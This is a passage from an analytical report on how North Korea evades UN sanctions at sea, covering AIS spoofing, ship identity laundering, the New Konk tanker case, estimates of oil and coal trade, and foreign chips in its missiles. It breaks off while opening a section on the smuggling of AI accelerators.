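
The *Sky Venus* worked at the second stage. It sailed under Palau's flag, filled its tanks at oil terminals and then met smaller vessels on the open sea, according to UN reports cited by The Korea Times (2023). By mid-2021 it allegedly acted as a mothership. Officials at the terminals would have seen a foreign tanker buying a legal product.

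The fourth stage became more important during the coronavirus pandemic. Some foreign tankers had previously sailed straight into North Korean ports. The UN Panel of Experts found that by early 2023 they were transferring their oil to North Korean tankers in the country's exclusive economic zone, and the North Korean tankers then took it ashore. Satellites recorded 25 of these North Korean tankers making deliveries between January and May 2023. Nine of them were on the UN list and could not lawfully have loaded in a foreign port (United Nations, 2023).

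Proof of a violation is therefore clearest in North Korean waters, where other governments have the least power to act. They have the most power at the loading terminal, but the shipment still looks legal at that point. Investigators often start with a tanker unloading at Nampo and work backwards to find its supplier.

### Disguises and how investigators see through them

Most larger cargo ships must carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio transmitter that broadcasts the ship's identity, position, course and speed so that other ships can avoid it. Shore stations and satellites pick up the signals, and companies sell the resulting tracks. The system does not check whether a signal is true, so a crew can enter another ship's details or feed the transmitter a false position. They can also turn it off.

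Ships broadcast two identity numbers. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) number stays with a ship for life, and the owner must display it on the hull. The flag state assigns the other number, the Maritime Mobile Service Identity (MMSI). Its first three digits normally identify that state, and it changes when the ship changes flag.

| Disguise | How it works | How investigators detect it | What can mislead them |
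|---|---|---|---|
| Turning off AIS | The ship disappears from tracking maps | They look for gaps in its track and for ships on radar images that send no signal | Poor reception also causes gaps, and honest crews turn AIS off where they fear pirates |
| False position | The ship appears to be somewhere else | They find open water at the claimed position, or a track that crosses land | The image must be from about the right time |
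| Borrowed identity number | The ship appears to be another vessel | They find one number in two places, or a hull of the wrong size | Sister ships can look nearly identical |
| Repainting | The ship no longer matches old photographs | They compare its length and deck layout, which paint does not change | Low-resolution images show few details |
| Shell owner | The registered owner is a company with no other business | They look for shared addresses, managers and registration dates | Many unrelated companies use the same registration agent |

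A gap in a ship's track is of little use to investigators until they compare its length with the distances the ship could have sailed. For example, a tanker travelling at 10 knots can cover 960 nautical miles during a four-day gap, enough to reach a meeting point 400 nautical miles away, spend some hours pumping oil and return. A six-hour gap would rule that meeting out. Investigators then look for satellite images of the meeting point from the days when the ship could have been there.

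Ordinary satellite cameras need daylight and a clear sky. Radar satellites send out their own signal, so they can find a ship at night or through cloud and roughly measure its length, but they cannot show its colour or name. Smugglers have adapted. The United Nations report describes shorter transfers, usually at dawn or dusk, and crews who combine several disguises on one voyage. Crews also change how heavily loaded a ship appears, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Zealand Conducts UN Patrol Targeting North Korean Sanctions Avoidance*. Even a clear picture of a tanker at a berth does not show exactly how much oil it has brought.

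The most elaborate disguise is identity laundering. An owner physically alters a ship and registers it as a different vessel to get a new IMO number, as Lloyd's List's *UN calls for more robust monitoring of subterfuge shipping* explains. A smuggler can then use the ship's old identity. For example, according to a draft Panel report seen by NK News, the *Hai Zhou 168*, a ship with a clean record, apparently got a new number after major alterations, and the sanctioned tanker *Subblic* sometimes used its old identity. This takes time and a cooperative shipyard, but a port official who only checks a ship's name and number against the sanctions list won't detect it.

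Private groups can now do much of this work. In April 2026 James Byrne, head of the Open Source Centre, showed the UN Security Council commercial satellite images of five ships that had recently loaded in North Korean ports. In March the *Peaceful 8* had broadcast positions on a voyage towards Russia's Far East. Images of those positions showed only water, while images from the same period showed a ship loading coal at Wonsan.

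The Russian-flagged *Orion* hardly hid. It broadcast its real position in the North Korean port of Songnim on 16, 18 and 20 April, and a satellite photographed coal going into its open hold on 19 April. Its crew or owner may have been careless, or may have expected that nobody would act on the evidence.

### The New Konk, 2019 to 2023

The tanker *New Konk* used nearly all of these disguises. It was built in a Japanese yard in 1991, and South Korean companies operated it for years as an ordinary ship. *We tracked a North Korean dark ship* (Hastings, Hasani and Goh, 2026) traces its later history, starting with a photograph from 19 June 2019 that shows it and another tanker, the *Vifine*, transferring oil at sea. The companies that owned the two ships shared an address in Hong Kong and had registered in the same month. The shared address would be weak evidence on its own, but together with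 the transfer and the registration dates, it suggests that the same people ran both ships.

In October 2019 the *New Konk* stopped broadcasting its own identification numbers. The next year it used the MMSI of the *Mouson 328*, another ship in the North Korean trade, which had switched to a new number. A database search for that MMSI would have found a real vessel with a plausible history. The Panel discovered this in August 2020, when a satellite image of the supposed *Mouson 328* showed a ship with the *New Konk*'s shape and dimensions.

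The *New Konk* then went to the Fujian Yihe Shipyard in eastern China. It arrived with a red deck and left with a green one, the name *F.Lonline* and a new MMSI beginning with 312, the code for Belize. The new identity came from a real ship, the formerly Thai-flagged *Smooth Sea 3*, whose own identity had been laundered, according to its entry in OpenSanctions, a public sanctions database.

OpenSanctions lists *Lifan*, *Lian*, *Haizhou 168* and *Fu Yuan Yu 98* among the *New Konk*'s aliases. In September 2021 the ship also used the MMSI of the *Leo*, a tanker registered in Belize. Late that year the *New Konk* and a similar tanker, the *Unica*, sent signals near two motherships, the *Xiang Shun* and the *Hong Hu*, before all four ships' signals disappeared. OpenSanctions records that the two smaller tankers' signals reappeared on the way towards North Korea's exclusive economic zone, then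 vanished again. Investigators would expect this pattern if the tankers had bought oil from the motherships, but the signals alone do not prove that they did.

In April 2023 the *New Konk* broadcast false positions, a method that the Panel had not seen before in North Korean smuggling. On 4 April its signal, under the name *F.Lonline*, appeared to pass through the Taiwan Strait into the South China Sea, but satellite images showed the ship in Sansha Bay, on the Chinese coast. Hastings and colleagues found it still there on 8 April. The *Unica* began broadcasting false positions at about the same time, probably to confuse anyone tracking the ships.

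While the false track continued, the real ship sailed north, broadcasting as the *Lifan*, and had turned off its signal by mid-April. On 21 April a satellite photographed a ship of similar length in waters where foreign tankers often transfer oil to North Korean ones. The Sansha Bay image is strong evidence that the ship's signal was false. The 21 April image is weaker evidence of where the ship went, because other tankers are the same length, but it fits the ship's direction, timing and earlier behaviour.

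In May a tanker using the name *Lian* appeared with an MMSI that had belonged to the *Joffa*, which the Panel had reported as scrapped the year before. The *New Konk* had met the *Joffa* at sea in December 2021, and the *Lian* followed a route like one the *New Konk* had taken in January 2022. The Panel therefore suspected that the *Lian* was the *New Konk*, and judged that the *New Konk* had probably come under North Korean control.

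Later in 2023 the tanker broke down and waited in North Korean waters for repairs. The researchers do not know whether it sailed again. A signal with its IMO number appeared in the South China Sea in June 2025, but they think another ship was almost certainly using the number. Governments had not stopped the *New Konk* in four years of detection, but age and poor maintenance seem to have done so.

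China had the best chances to impound the ship, which spent time in a Chinese yard and sheltered in Sansha Bay. But as The News Minute points out, the false identities gave officials a way to deny knowing which ship it was. This excuse becomes less convincing once the UN has published the ship's aliases, measurements and photographs.

### Patrols that watch and report

Several governments also use ships and aircraft to look for smugglers. The Enforcement Coordination Cell, which the United States set up in 2018 at the naval base in Yokosuka, Japan, helps them share information and plan patrols. Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States take part, and others, such as Germany and the Netherlands, have sent warships. Some of the patrol aircraft fly from Kadena air base on Okinawa.

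In September 2026 New Zealand finished a patrol of the Yellow Sea and the East China Sea, part of a three-month deployment in the wider region. It sent the frigate *Te Mana*, the supply ship *Aotearoa* and two helicopters that could find ships beyond the frigate's horizon. The frigate covered about 180,000 square nautical miles. The navy says it monitored seven vessels of interest and broadcast 60 deterrence messages by radio, The Maritime Executive reports. New Zealand began these patrols in 2018, but this was the first that the *Te Mana* had joined.

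The mission was to report suspect vessels, and the published results do not mention boardings or seizures. The consent rule explains much of this. If a frigate sees a foreign tanker beside a North Korean one, the transfer may be over by the time a foreign ministry gets an answer about boarding the foreign ship.

A crew on the spot can still collect evidence that a satellite may miss. It can read a half-painted name, photograph hoses running between two hulls and follow a tanker that has turned off its signal. Smugglers who hear the radio messages know they have been seen, and may break off a transfer or move elsewhere. It is hard to judge how often this works, because seven vessels in such a large area might mean that smugglers stayed away, hid successfully or traded somewhere the frigate could not go.

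The United Nations reported that by 2023 North Korean ships were transferring goods in North Korea's territorial sea, including near the island of Cho-do, and exporting coal in Chinese waters. A warship cannot gather intelligence in another country's territorial sea and still claim innocent passage, so monitoring there has to rely on satellites. Patrols in international waters carry risks too. In May 2024 a Chinese fighter released flares near an Australian navy helicopter that was on a sanctions mission over the Yellow Sea.

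### What can follow detection

Once investigators have identified a ship, governments can make it harder to operate. They can do part of this without the Committee, because paragraphs 11 and 12 of UN Security Council resolution 2397 apply as soon as a state has reasonable grounds to believe that a ship was involved in violations.

The insurance ban in paragraph 11 also covers foreign-owned tankers. The Council's 2016 ban applied only to vessels that North Korea owned, controlled or operated, according to the text circulated by the Hong Kong Marine Department. The Committee can exempt a ship it finds is used only for humanitarian purposes or for ordinary people's livelihoods.

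Once a flag state has deregistered a ship under paragraph 12, states must also stop their classification societies from serving it. These societies are private organisations that survey a ship's hull and engines and certify that it meets technical standards. Without their certificates, a ship has trouble finding a reputable insurer or flag state.

These measures threaten the owner of a mothership more than the owner of a ship like the *New Konk*. A mothership has to keep loading at commercial terminals, which usually ask for valid insurance and registration. An old tanker under North Korean control can shelter in a bay, use forged papers and meet its suppliers at sea.

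The ban on re-registration also depends on states checking one another's records. Three of the five ships that Byrne presented in April 2026 had recently lost their flags, but one, the *Dream Wave*, had recently gained Tanzania's. If the previous flag state had removed the ship under paragraph 12, Tanzania needed the Committee's approval to register it. Paragraph 12 did not restrict registration if the official reason for the removal was something else, such as unpaid fees.

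Paragraph 13, on AIS, is weaker. The Council expressed concern that ships under North Korean control turn off their transmitters, and called on states to be more vigilant. It did not create a penalty or mention foreign ships that do the same. Lloyd's List reports that the Panel later suggested that classification societies look for extra AIS transmitters during safety inspections and certify that each ship has only one working transmitter. A second transmitter would let a crew broadcast a false identity at sea and the true one in port.

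The Committee can go further by listing a ship. Under paragraph 12 of resolution 2321, it may order the flag state to deregister the ship or send it to a particular port, ban it from ports everywhere, and freeze it as an asset. A national decision affects only one country's companies, registry and ports, whereas a listing binds every UN member. A listing also makes it harder for port officials to say they were unaware of the suspicion.

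### Seven ships before the Committee

In May 2025, the Open Source Centre began publishing evidence on most of the ships now before the Committee. Byrne told the Council that his team had tracked the *Armani*, the *Cartier*, the *Casio*, the *Sophia*, the *Yi Li 1* and the *An Yu* carrying coal and iron ore out of North Korea, according to the United Nations. gCaptain's *U.S. Moves to Designate Six Ships in UN Bid* reports that the six had made at least 18 voyages, 17 of which ended in Chinese ports.

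The United States prepared to nominate seven ships that November, and Nichols (2025) noted that Russia and China could oppose the move. Washington submitted the names in December. They included all of the first six except the *An Yu*, plus the *Flyfree* and the *Mars*. At the Council's meeting on 30 April 2026, the American representative complained that the nominations were still under review and promised to nominate the five ships in Byrne's new evidence as well.

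On 29 May ten governments, including the United States, Britain and France, and the EU's diplomatic service called on the Committee to "act swiftly" on the seven (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint Statement on DPRK Sanctions Accountability*, 2026). Three of the Council's five permanent members therefore publicly supported the request, but the number of supporters makes no difference because the Committee decides by consensus.

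The Committee considers nominations in private, and no public record shows which members held these up or why. Russia and China did not mention the seven ships in their main statements on 30 April, though both gave general reasons for opposing more pressure. Russia's representative argued that the sanctions had lost their relevance and that the Council should ease them on humanitarian grounds. The representative also argued that Byrne was biased because his organisation had close ties to the British military and political establishment. China's representative criticised American reliance on sanctions and said the Council should encourage dialogue and use the provisions for adjusting the measures.

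These arguments concern whether the sanctions are wise, and a government can reasonably make them when the Council debates changing the rules. They don't bear on whether particular ships loaded banned coal. Byrne's connections are a fair reason to check his evidence, which other governments can do by buying the same satellite images and tracking the same signals. Russia and China also have interests at stake, since most of the voyages reported in 2025 ended in China and two of the five ships added in 2026 flew the Russian flag.

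The Committee moved much faster when the Council gave it a deadline. Paragraph 6 of resolution 2375 told it to list ships that had carried banned goods from North Korea and to report within 15 days. If the Committee had not acted by then, the Council would complete the list within another seven days. The port ban on the first four ships took effect 24 days after the resolution passed. The Council also told the Committee to keep updating the list as it learned of new violations, but set no deadline for that.

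Holds can last at most nine months, so any hold from December 2025 should have expired in September 2026. A member that still opposed the listings would then have to object outright. The Committee's update of 13 November, which Mr. Sanctions reproduced, added no ships. The lack of a chair may also have slowed the Committee's work. Security Council Report expected China, as the Council's president in May, to brief members on that work in place of a chair.

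The Korea Times reports that South Korea seized one of the seven, the *Prada* (formerly the *Sophia*), without waiting for it to be listed. The other six can still use any port whose government will admit them.

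## Judging the results for bulk goods and for small components

Seizures can rise because inspectors have improved or because smugglers are sending more, so a rise alone doesn't show that sanctions work, though governments often cite seizures as evidence that they do. *Cambodia seized three ships for carrying North Korean cargo, US says* (Kim, 2026) reports that the United States presented those seizures as part of its effort to strengthen enforcement in Cambodia. To judge interdiction, an analyst needs to know how much cargo still arrives, what North Korea pays to get it, and how much would have arrived without interdiction.

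Analysts can estimate how much oil and coal gets through because satellites can photograph the ships. They usually learn that an electronic part was delivered only when somebody finds it in a weapon. Nobody can observe what would have happened without interdiction, but trade before the bans offers a rough comparison.

### Oil deliveries and the cap

The refined oil sales to North Korea that two governments reported to the 1718 Committee for 2024 came to about 60 per cent of the annual cap of 500,000 barrels, according to *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025). The report is by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), which eleven governments set up after the Panel of Experts closed.

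For other estimates, analysts identify each tanker that delivers to North Korea, look up its capacity, assume how full it was, and add up the results. For example, a tanker that can hold 2,500 tons of diesel and is 90 per cent full carries about 17,000 barrels. Thirty such deliveries would use up the year's allowance.

Global Trade Review's *North Korea scaling up vessel acquisition to dodge fuel import cap* (2023) reports that in 2022, 52 countries gave the UN evidence of 45 tanker deliveries between January and August. The countries estimated the total at nearly 800,000 barrels and argued that it would exceed the 500,000-barrel cap even if the tankers were only 60 per cent full. If so, the tankers could hold more than 833,000 barrels in total, so the estimate of nearly 800,000 already assumed that they were not completely full.

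| Period | Basis of the estimate | Estimated deliveries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to August 2022 | 45 tanker deliveries | Nearly 800,000 barrels | Global Trade Review |
| January to September 2023 | 87 tanker deliveries | Two to three times the annual cap | Panel of Experts |
| March to October 2024 | 43 tanker visits to one Russian terminal | Over 1 million barrels | MSMT |
| All of 2025 | South Korean intelligence, method not public | Over 3.5 million barrels | National Intelligence Service |

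The 2023 figures come from the Panel's last report, which 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts* summarises. The Open Source Centre and the BBC produced the 2024 estimate from satellite images. Yu Yong-weon, an opposition member of South Korea's parliament, made the 2025 figure public. He said the country's National Intelligence Service had put imports at more than seven times the cap (The Korea Times' *N. Korea exports 1.5 mil. tons of coal in 2025 despite sanctions* (2026)). Yu was criticising the government for imposing no new sanctions of its own, so he had a reason to stress high figures.

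Russia and China have disputed such estimates for years. In 2018 and 2019, they blocked American requests for the Committee to declare that North Korea had exceeded the cap, and asked for more detail on individual deliveries. Their request for detail had some basis, since photographs don't show how full a tanker is, and analysts may count one cargo twice if it changes ships.

These weaknesses could change the size of the excess, but they probably don't account for all of it. For North Korea to have stayed within the cap in 2022, its tankers would have had to sail more than 40 per cent empty on average, which makes little sense for smugglers who take a risk on every voyage. For it to have stayed within the cap in 2025, the estimate would have to be seven times too high. Russia could settle much of the argument by publishing its sales, but Yu says it stopped reporting them to the Committee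 more than two years ago, according to *North Korea exceeds UN oil import cap by seven times*, an article from the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media.

The cap still had some effect for a time. The United States estimated that North Korea imported about 4.5 million barrels of refined oil in 2016, before the Council set any limit. Estimates for 2022 and 2023 are well below that, although the pandemic also cut trade. By 2025, imports were back to more than three-quarters of the 2016 level.

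### Coal exports

The National Intelligence Service estimated that North Korea exported about 1.5 million tons of coal in 2025, although the Council has banned all such exports since 2017. Exporters have tried to sell more by labelling the coal as Russian. *Uptick in North Korean ships at Russian port suggests coal smuggling scheme* (Sokolin, 2026) reported in November 2026 that at least 13 North Korean ships, some under sanctions, had broadcast positions near a coal terminal in Russia's Far East within a month. These positions fit relabelling, but they do not prove that the ships loaded or unloaded coal.

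The Seoul-based Citizens' Alliance for North Korean Human Rights (NKHR) calls the official estimate of 1.5 million tons a "bare minimum", according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026). The group points out that a bulk carrier holds about 39,000 tons, so the estimate amounts to fewer than 40 voyages a year. But many ships in this trade are smaller. The *Prada*, which South Korea seized in 2026, can carry 17,400 tons, and ships of that size would need 86 voyages. The official estimate may be too low, but the number of voyages alone does not show that.

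Chinese customs recorded about 22 million tons of coal imports from North Korea in 2016, before the ban. Even if the true figure for 2025 were three times the official estimate, it would be only a fifth of that.

Income from coal has probably fallen too. The Asia Business Daily reports that North Korea earned an estimated $500 million to $600 million from banned sand and coal in 2019. The coal aboard the *Wise Honest* in 2018 was worth about $120 a ton, and at that price 1.5 million tons would bring in $180 million. Lloyd's List cites Open Source Centre research that puts income from iron ore and coal sold to China lower still, at tens of millions of dollars. These estimates cover different goods and years, but none suggests that coal income has risen since 2019.

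The coal ban seems to have reduced trade much more than the oil cap has, probably because North Korea has to find buyers for its coal. Chinese steel mills and power companies once bought it openly under ordinary contracts, and most of them can get legal coal elsewhere. For oil, North Korea needs only one willing supplier with a port nearby. The drop in coal exports therefore supports import bans that a large buying country enforces on its own companies more than it supports stopping ships at sea.

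### Counting ships and transfers

Much of the recent evidence on shipping comes from a study that NKHR published in June 2026 with Data Desk, a British research group. They combined ship-tracking data, satellite images and witness testimony, and identified 47 high-risk vessels in the mineral trade, according to All Eyes on Wagner's *Sailing Sanctions* (2026). Some of these ships were already under sanctions, and others behaved in similar ways. The study has three main measures:

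- Visits to foreign ports by sanctioned ships rose from 4 in 2019 to 25 in 2025.
- Suspected ship-to-ship transfers reached 91 in 2025, the most in eleven years.
- Sightings of large ships at five North Korean ports rose from 783 in 2019 to 3,756 in 2025.

The port visits come from tracking data, so they include only ships whose signals revealed them. North Korean ships must have visited foreign waters more often in 2019 than the four recorded port calls suggest. *Photos capture North Korea ships sanctions busting in Chinese waters* reports that eight North Korean vessels, several carrying banned coal, were anchored off the Chinese port of Ningbo-Zhoushan on one day that October. The increase to 25 could mean that ships made more visits, or that their crews became less careful about hiding them. Either would be bad for enforcement, but trade would have grown only if ships made more visits.

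Analysts usually suspect a transfer when two ships stay close together at low speed for several hours. This method can wrongly include ships that are waiting or refueling, and it misses ships that have turned off their transmitters. Lloyd's List reports that the vast majority of North Korea's ore and coal voyages to China involve a false signal or none. The true number of transfers could therefore be far above 91, and the trend in the count depends on whether ships have become harder or easier to track.

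The port sightings avoid this problem because a ship can't hide from a satellite by turning off its radio. But analysts count the same ship again each time it appears, and the total includes ships with lawful cargoes such as food. There are also more commercial satellites than in 2019, so analysts would probably have seen more ships even if traffic had stayed the same. More than 3,000 of the sightings in 2025 were at Nampo, the main coal port, up from 554 there in 2019. An increase that large probably reflects some real growth in traffic, though not necessarily a fivefold increase in smuggling.

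Nobody knows the size of the fleet either. Hastings and colleagues write that it may include up to 750 vessels, about sixteen times the number that NKHR and Data Desk identified in the mineral trade. Without a reliable total, analysts cannot calculate what share of North Korea's smuggling ships governments have stopped.

### The end of the Panel and the monitoring team

On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed a resolution to renew the Panel of Experts for another year. Thirteen Council members voted for it and China abstained. According to 38 North, Russia and China had wanted to add a clause during the negotiations ending the sanctions themselves after a year.

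MSMT argues that Russia closed the Panel to avoid scrutiny of its own arms purchases. In its last report, the Panel had traced containers from the North Korean port of Rajin to Russia aboard two ships, the *Angara* and the *Maria*. 38 North thought the evidence fell just short of proving arms shipments. In April 2025, Russia and North Korea officially confirmed North Korea's military support. This makes MSMT's explanation more plausible, though the governments behind MSMT oppose Russia in the war.

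MSMT has published three reports. The first, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia and included a few pages on oil and ships. The second, that October, covered cyber operations and IT workers, according to the UK government. The third, *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), was published in September. MSMT warned 35 countries beforehand that they would appear in it, which gave them a chance to respond or send workers home.

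These reports are useful, but they do not replace the Panel's regular record. The Panel published 20 reports in 14 years, which let readers compare oil deliveries and shipping methods from one year to the next. Each MSMT report covers one subject, and none has yet focused on smuggling at sea. MSMT relies mainly on information from its eleven members, the United States and ten partners. Some Council members feel that it lacks the authority of a UN body, and Security Council Report suggests that it could gain credibility by admitting more countries and explaining how it works.

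Governments do act on its findings. In October 2026, eleven countries and the European Union issued a statement highlighting the findings and welcoming new American, Australian and European sanctions over cyber activity and overseas workers, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). These sanctions target people and money more than ships.

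MSMT's first report also shows how far estimates can differ when nobody has a mandate to reconcile them. It includes one member government's estimate that Russian ships carried up to 9 million artillery and rocket rounds from North Korea in 2024, and the Open Source Centre's estimate of 4.2 to 5.8 million between August 2023 and March 2025. The second estimate covers a longer period but counts only the two main calibres.

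### Lost monitoring or trade with Russia?

Figures on ship acquisitions suggest that smuggling began to grow before the veto, although NKHR links the growth to the loss of the Panel. A comparison between 2019 and 2025 cannot show when the growth began. Of the ships active under the North Korean flag in 2024, North Korea had acquired three to six a year from 2018 to 2021, 15 in 2022 and 26 in 2023, according to The Korea Daily's *North Korea accelerates illegal ship acquisitions to evade sanctions, replacing older fleet*.

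Tanker deliveries followed a similar path. The United States counted 148 in less than eight months of 2018, then 45 in eight months of 2022 and 87 in nine months of 2023. Part of the later growth was a recovery, because North Korea had closed its borders in early 2020 during the pandemic. The Panel had also reported that North Korea exceeded the oil cap every year from 2018. Although the Panel's reports could embarrass governments, they did not make those governments comply.

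Trade with Russia probably explains more of the recent increase in oil. North Korea began sending arms to Russia in September 2023, six months before the veto, and by 2024 its tankers were loading openly at a Russian terminal. According to UNITED24 Media, a research institute linked to South Korean intelligence estimates that North Korea may have earned up to $14 billion from military cooperation with Russia. Even a tenth of that would be several times what the 1.5 million tons of coal would have sold for.

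Interdiction was never likely to stop this trade. Russian ships carried the ammunition directly from Rajin to Russian ports, and missiles went mostly by rail or on Russian military aircraft. No third country had a chance to inspect the cargo, and a search at sea would have required Russia's consent as the flag state. If the Panel had survived, it could have reported the shipments but not prevented them.

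The loss of the Panel may have mattered more in countries that did not want to be known for helping North Korea. A port or ship registry that once expected a letter from UN investigators now has less reason to check its customers. Researchers could test this by comparing trade by destination and month. If the loss of monitoring caused the growth, smuggling through countries other than Russia should also have increased after April 2024. The annual totals that NKHR and Data Desk published are not detailed enough to distinguish the two explanations, but the timing and the oil figures both suggest that Russia is the more likely one.

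### Luxury cars as a test of the smuggling routes

Small components are much harder to count, so researchers have studied more visible goods that travel by the same routes. Kuo and Arterburn (2019), in a study for the American research group C4ADS, used luxury cars. An armoured Mercedes is easy to spot in trade records and in port. North Korea needs a trusted middleman, foreign money and a freight company to obtain one, and it needs much the same to obtain missile parts.

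Investigators traced two armoured Mercedes-Maybach limousines worth more than $500,000 each. The cars left Rotterdam in containers in June 2018 and passed through Dalian in China, Osaka in Japan and Busan in South Korea. In October, a freighter carrying them left Busan for the Russian Far East and then stopped broadcasting its position. A few months later, Kim Jong Un appeared on North Korean television with a car of the same model.

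Officials in at least four countries thus had a chance to open the containers, including Japan and South Korea, which had strong reasons to enforce the sanctions. Kuo and Arterburn found more than 800 luxury vehicles in shipments to North Korea, and as many as 90 countries that had supplied luxury goods between 2015 and 2017. One reason these goods got through was that the Council had banned luxury goods without defining them. Only 13 countries' lists of banned goods were public, and ten of those lacked the standard customs codes that would have helped officials elsewhere apply them.

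If a two-car shipment could pass through all these ports, a box of electronics probably could too. But the shipment shows only that the route was open, not how often smugglers failed or what they charged. Kim may also be willing to pay almost any price for a limousine, whereas a weapons factory has to buy parts regularly and within a budget.

A second case from the study suggests that a seizure can change how a smuggler works without stopping him. In January 2008, Chong Rin Chae, a South Korean living in Japan, tried to send two tanker trucks to North Korea through Busan. Japan feared that North Korea could convert the trucks to carry missiles, and South Korean officials seized them. Later that year, Chong sent four used Mercedes cars and 34 pianos through China instead, and they reached North Korea. Japanese police arrested him in May 2009.

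### Foreign electronics in North Korean missiles

Wreckage provides the most direct evidence about components. After North Korea launched a satellite in December 2012, South Korea's navy recovered parts of the Unha-3 rocket from the Yellow Sea. Investigators found components from several countries, including China, Britain, Switzerland and the United States. South Korea's defence ministry said these were ordinary commercial products that international missile controls did not cover.

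Investigators got a much better sample after Russia fired a North Korean missile at the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv on 2 January 2024. Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation that traces weapons, examined the wreckage within weeks. Its report *North Korean missile relies on recent electronic components* (2024) describes more than 290 foreign electronic components of 50 models, most of them from the navigation system. They carried the marks of 26 companies in China, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United States. Three-quarters of the components were linked to American companies.

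CAR withheld the companies' names because it wanted their help in tracing the parts. A company's brand on a chip does not show that the company broke the rules, or even that it made the chip. Many firms design chips that other companies manufacture, and CAR's wider investigations in Ukraine have found counterfeits.

About half of the components had a readable date code, and more than three-quarters of those codes showed production between 2021 and 2023. The codes also showed that the missile could not have been assembled before March 2023. The newest parts therefore left the factory, reached North Korea and went into a missile that Russia received and fired, all in less than ten months. Interdiction may have raised the price of these parts, but it cannot have delayed them by more than a few months.

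By April 2025, CAR had documented ten missiles of the same type, some of them built in 2024, according to *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025), a study written jointly with CAR. CAR has found no sign that North Korea makes its own microchips for these weapons, so the factories still depend on imports.

The investigators traced two components to a European manufacturer, which had legally sold them to a distributor in Hong Kong. The distributor's records listed three wholesalers in China as the customers. One of the wholesalers had taken part in trade shows between China and North Korea since at least 2009, and Kim Jong Il, North Korea's leader at the time, had reportedly visited it in the mid-2000s. No available record shows who took the parts into North Korea.

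Each sale up to that point may have been lawful. Makers often told CAR that export controls had not covered their products when they sold them. One European company explained that its part had many civilian uses, was sold through several distributors, and had no serial number. The Council's 2017 ban on electrical equipment covers such parts, but customs officers can enforce it only if they know the parts are going to North Korea.

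Inspectors rarely find the components partly because the quantities are so small. North Korea gave Russia at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024, according to MSMT. If each had 290 foreign components, 100 missiles would need 29,000. At an average of five grams each, these would weigh about 145 kilograms and fit in the back of a car. By comparison, a year's oil at the 2025 level would fill around 200 small tankers.

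CAR's work suggests that large distributors are a better place to intervene. CAR sent more than 1,500 tracing requests about Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons, and many of the supply chains led back to a handful of these companies. Arab News reports that experts think the Kharkiv wreckage could help expose procurement networks, even though it showed how hard the sanctions are to enforce.

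### Did interdiction fail, or did it raise the cost?

Many people who have studied this record conclude that interdiction failed. North Korea has more nuclear warheads than when the sanctions began, its missiles contain new foreign chips, and it imports several times the oil it is allowed. 38 North wrote in 2024 that the sanctions had "reached a failure point" and that North Korea had found other income. The Panel was investigating the theft of about $3 billion in cryptocurrency over six years, and some governments believed that cybercrime, which ship inspections cannot stop, brought in half of the country's foreign earnings.

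Others see interdiction as a way to make smuggling more expensive. North Korea has to buy old ships, pay intermediaries, send cargo by long routes and accept lower prices for its coal, and it still loses some shipments. On this view, a part getting through does not prove that the sanctions failed, because they still left North Korea with less money and fewer goods than it would otherwise have had. The sharp fall in coal exports supports this argument. But the argument is too easy to make, because its defenders can claim a hidden cost for almost any shipment that gets through.

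Prices would help settle the dispute. For bulk goods, researchers could compare what North Korea pays for diesel with the price in a nearby Chinese port, and what buyers pay for its coal with the price of similar Russian coal. If interdiction works as a tax, these gaps should widen when enforcement increases and narrow when it weakens. Court records could provide some of the figures. For example, the operators of the *Wise Honest* sent money through an American bank. If investigators knew how much of it paid for freight, they could compare that amount with the ordinary rate for the route.

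A markup matters less for small components. Suppose the 290 parts in a missile would normally cost $20 each, or $5,800 in all. Even if smugglers charged ten times that, the parts would cost $58,000, which a government that builds ballistic missiles can easily afford. By contrast, paying an extra $10 a barrel for 3.5 million barrels of oil would cost $35 million every year. Higher prices can therefore hurt North Korea's oil and coal trade while barely affecting its missile production.

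For components, delay, scarcity and poor quality would be better signs of success. Investigators can detect some of this from date codes. In one Russian cruise missile that CAR examined, Russian companies had made 29 per cent of the parts dated 2021 but 94 per cent of those dated 2024, which suggests that sanctions had pushed the factory towards domestic suppliers. North Korea does not appear to have domestic microchip suppliers to turn to, so if interdiction were working, its missiles should contain older chips, more counterfeits or parts salvaged from other equipment. But the Kharkiv missile contained mostly recent chips.

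Wreckage is still biased evidence, because it comes only from missiles that North Korea managed to finish. It doesn't show how many orders failed or how long factories stood idle for lack of a part. Procurement records, such as an arrested broker's messages and invoices, would show this through the prices offered, the suppliers who refused and the time between order and delivery. Until investigators publish enough of these records, the evidence suggests that inspections and interdiction did moderate harm to North Korea's bulk trade, at least until Russia opened its ports, and had very little effect on its supply of missile electronics.

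## How AI accelerators are smuggled through trading hubs

Like the electronics in North Korean missiles, AI accelerators are worth a lot for their weight and travel as ordinary commercial freight. But no UN resolution bans them, and a company in Singapore or Malaysia can usually own them lawfully. The main restriction comes from the US Department of Commerce, which since October 2022 has required a licence to export the most powerful accelerators to China. Its rules also cover re-exports, so an owner in Malaysia needs a licence to send an American-made server on to a Chinese buyer. The usual offence is diversion, which means sending goods exported to one buyer or country on to another that is not allowed to have them.

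Most of what the public knows about this trade comes from American criminal cases, and much of the detail below is what prosecutors have alleged in indictments and complaints but not yet proved. A guilty plea is stronger evidence, but it covers only what one defendant admits and doesn't prove the case against the others.

### From the order to the final buyer

A smuggler first needs a buyer that the seller will accept. In a case in Tampa, Florida, prosecutors allege that four people bought accelerators through a company called Janford Realtor. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) notes that, despite its name, the company never took part in a property deal. Another case concerns an alleged attempt to buy chips for China through Thailand. The Department of Justice published messages from June 2023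 in which one defendant warned that a seller wanted details of the buyer's customers and revenue, and another replied that he had faked those details weeks before.

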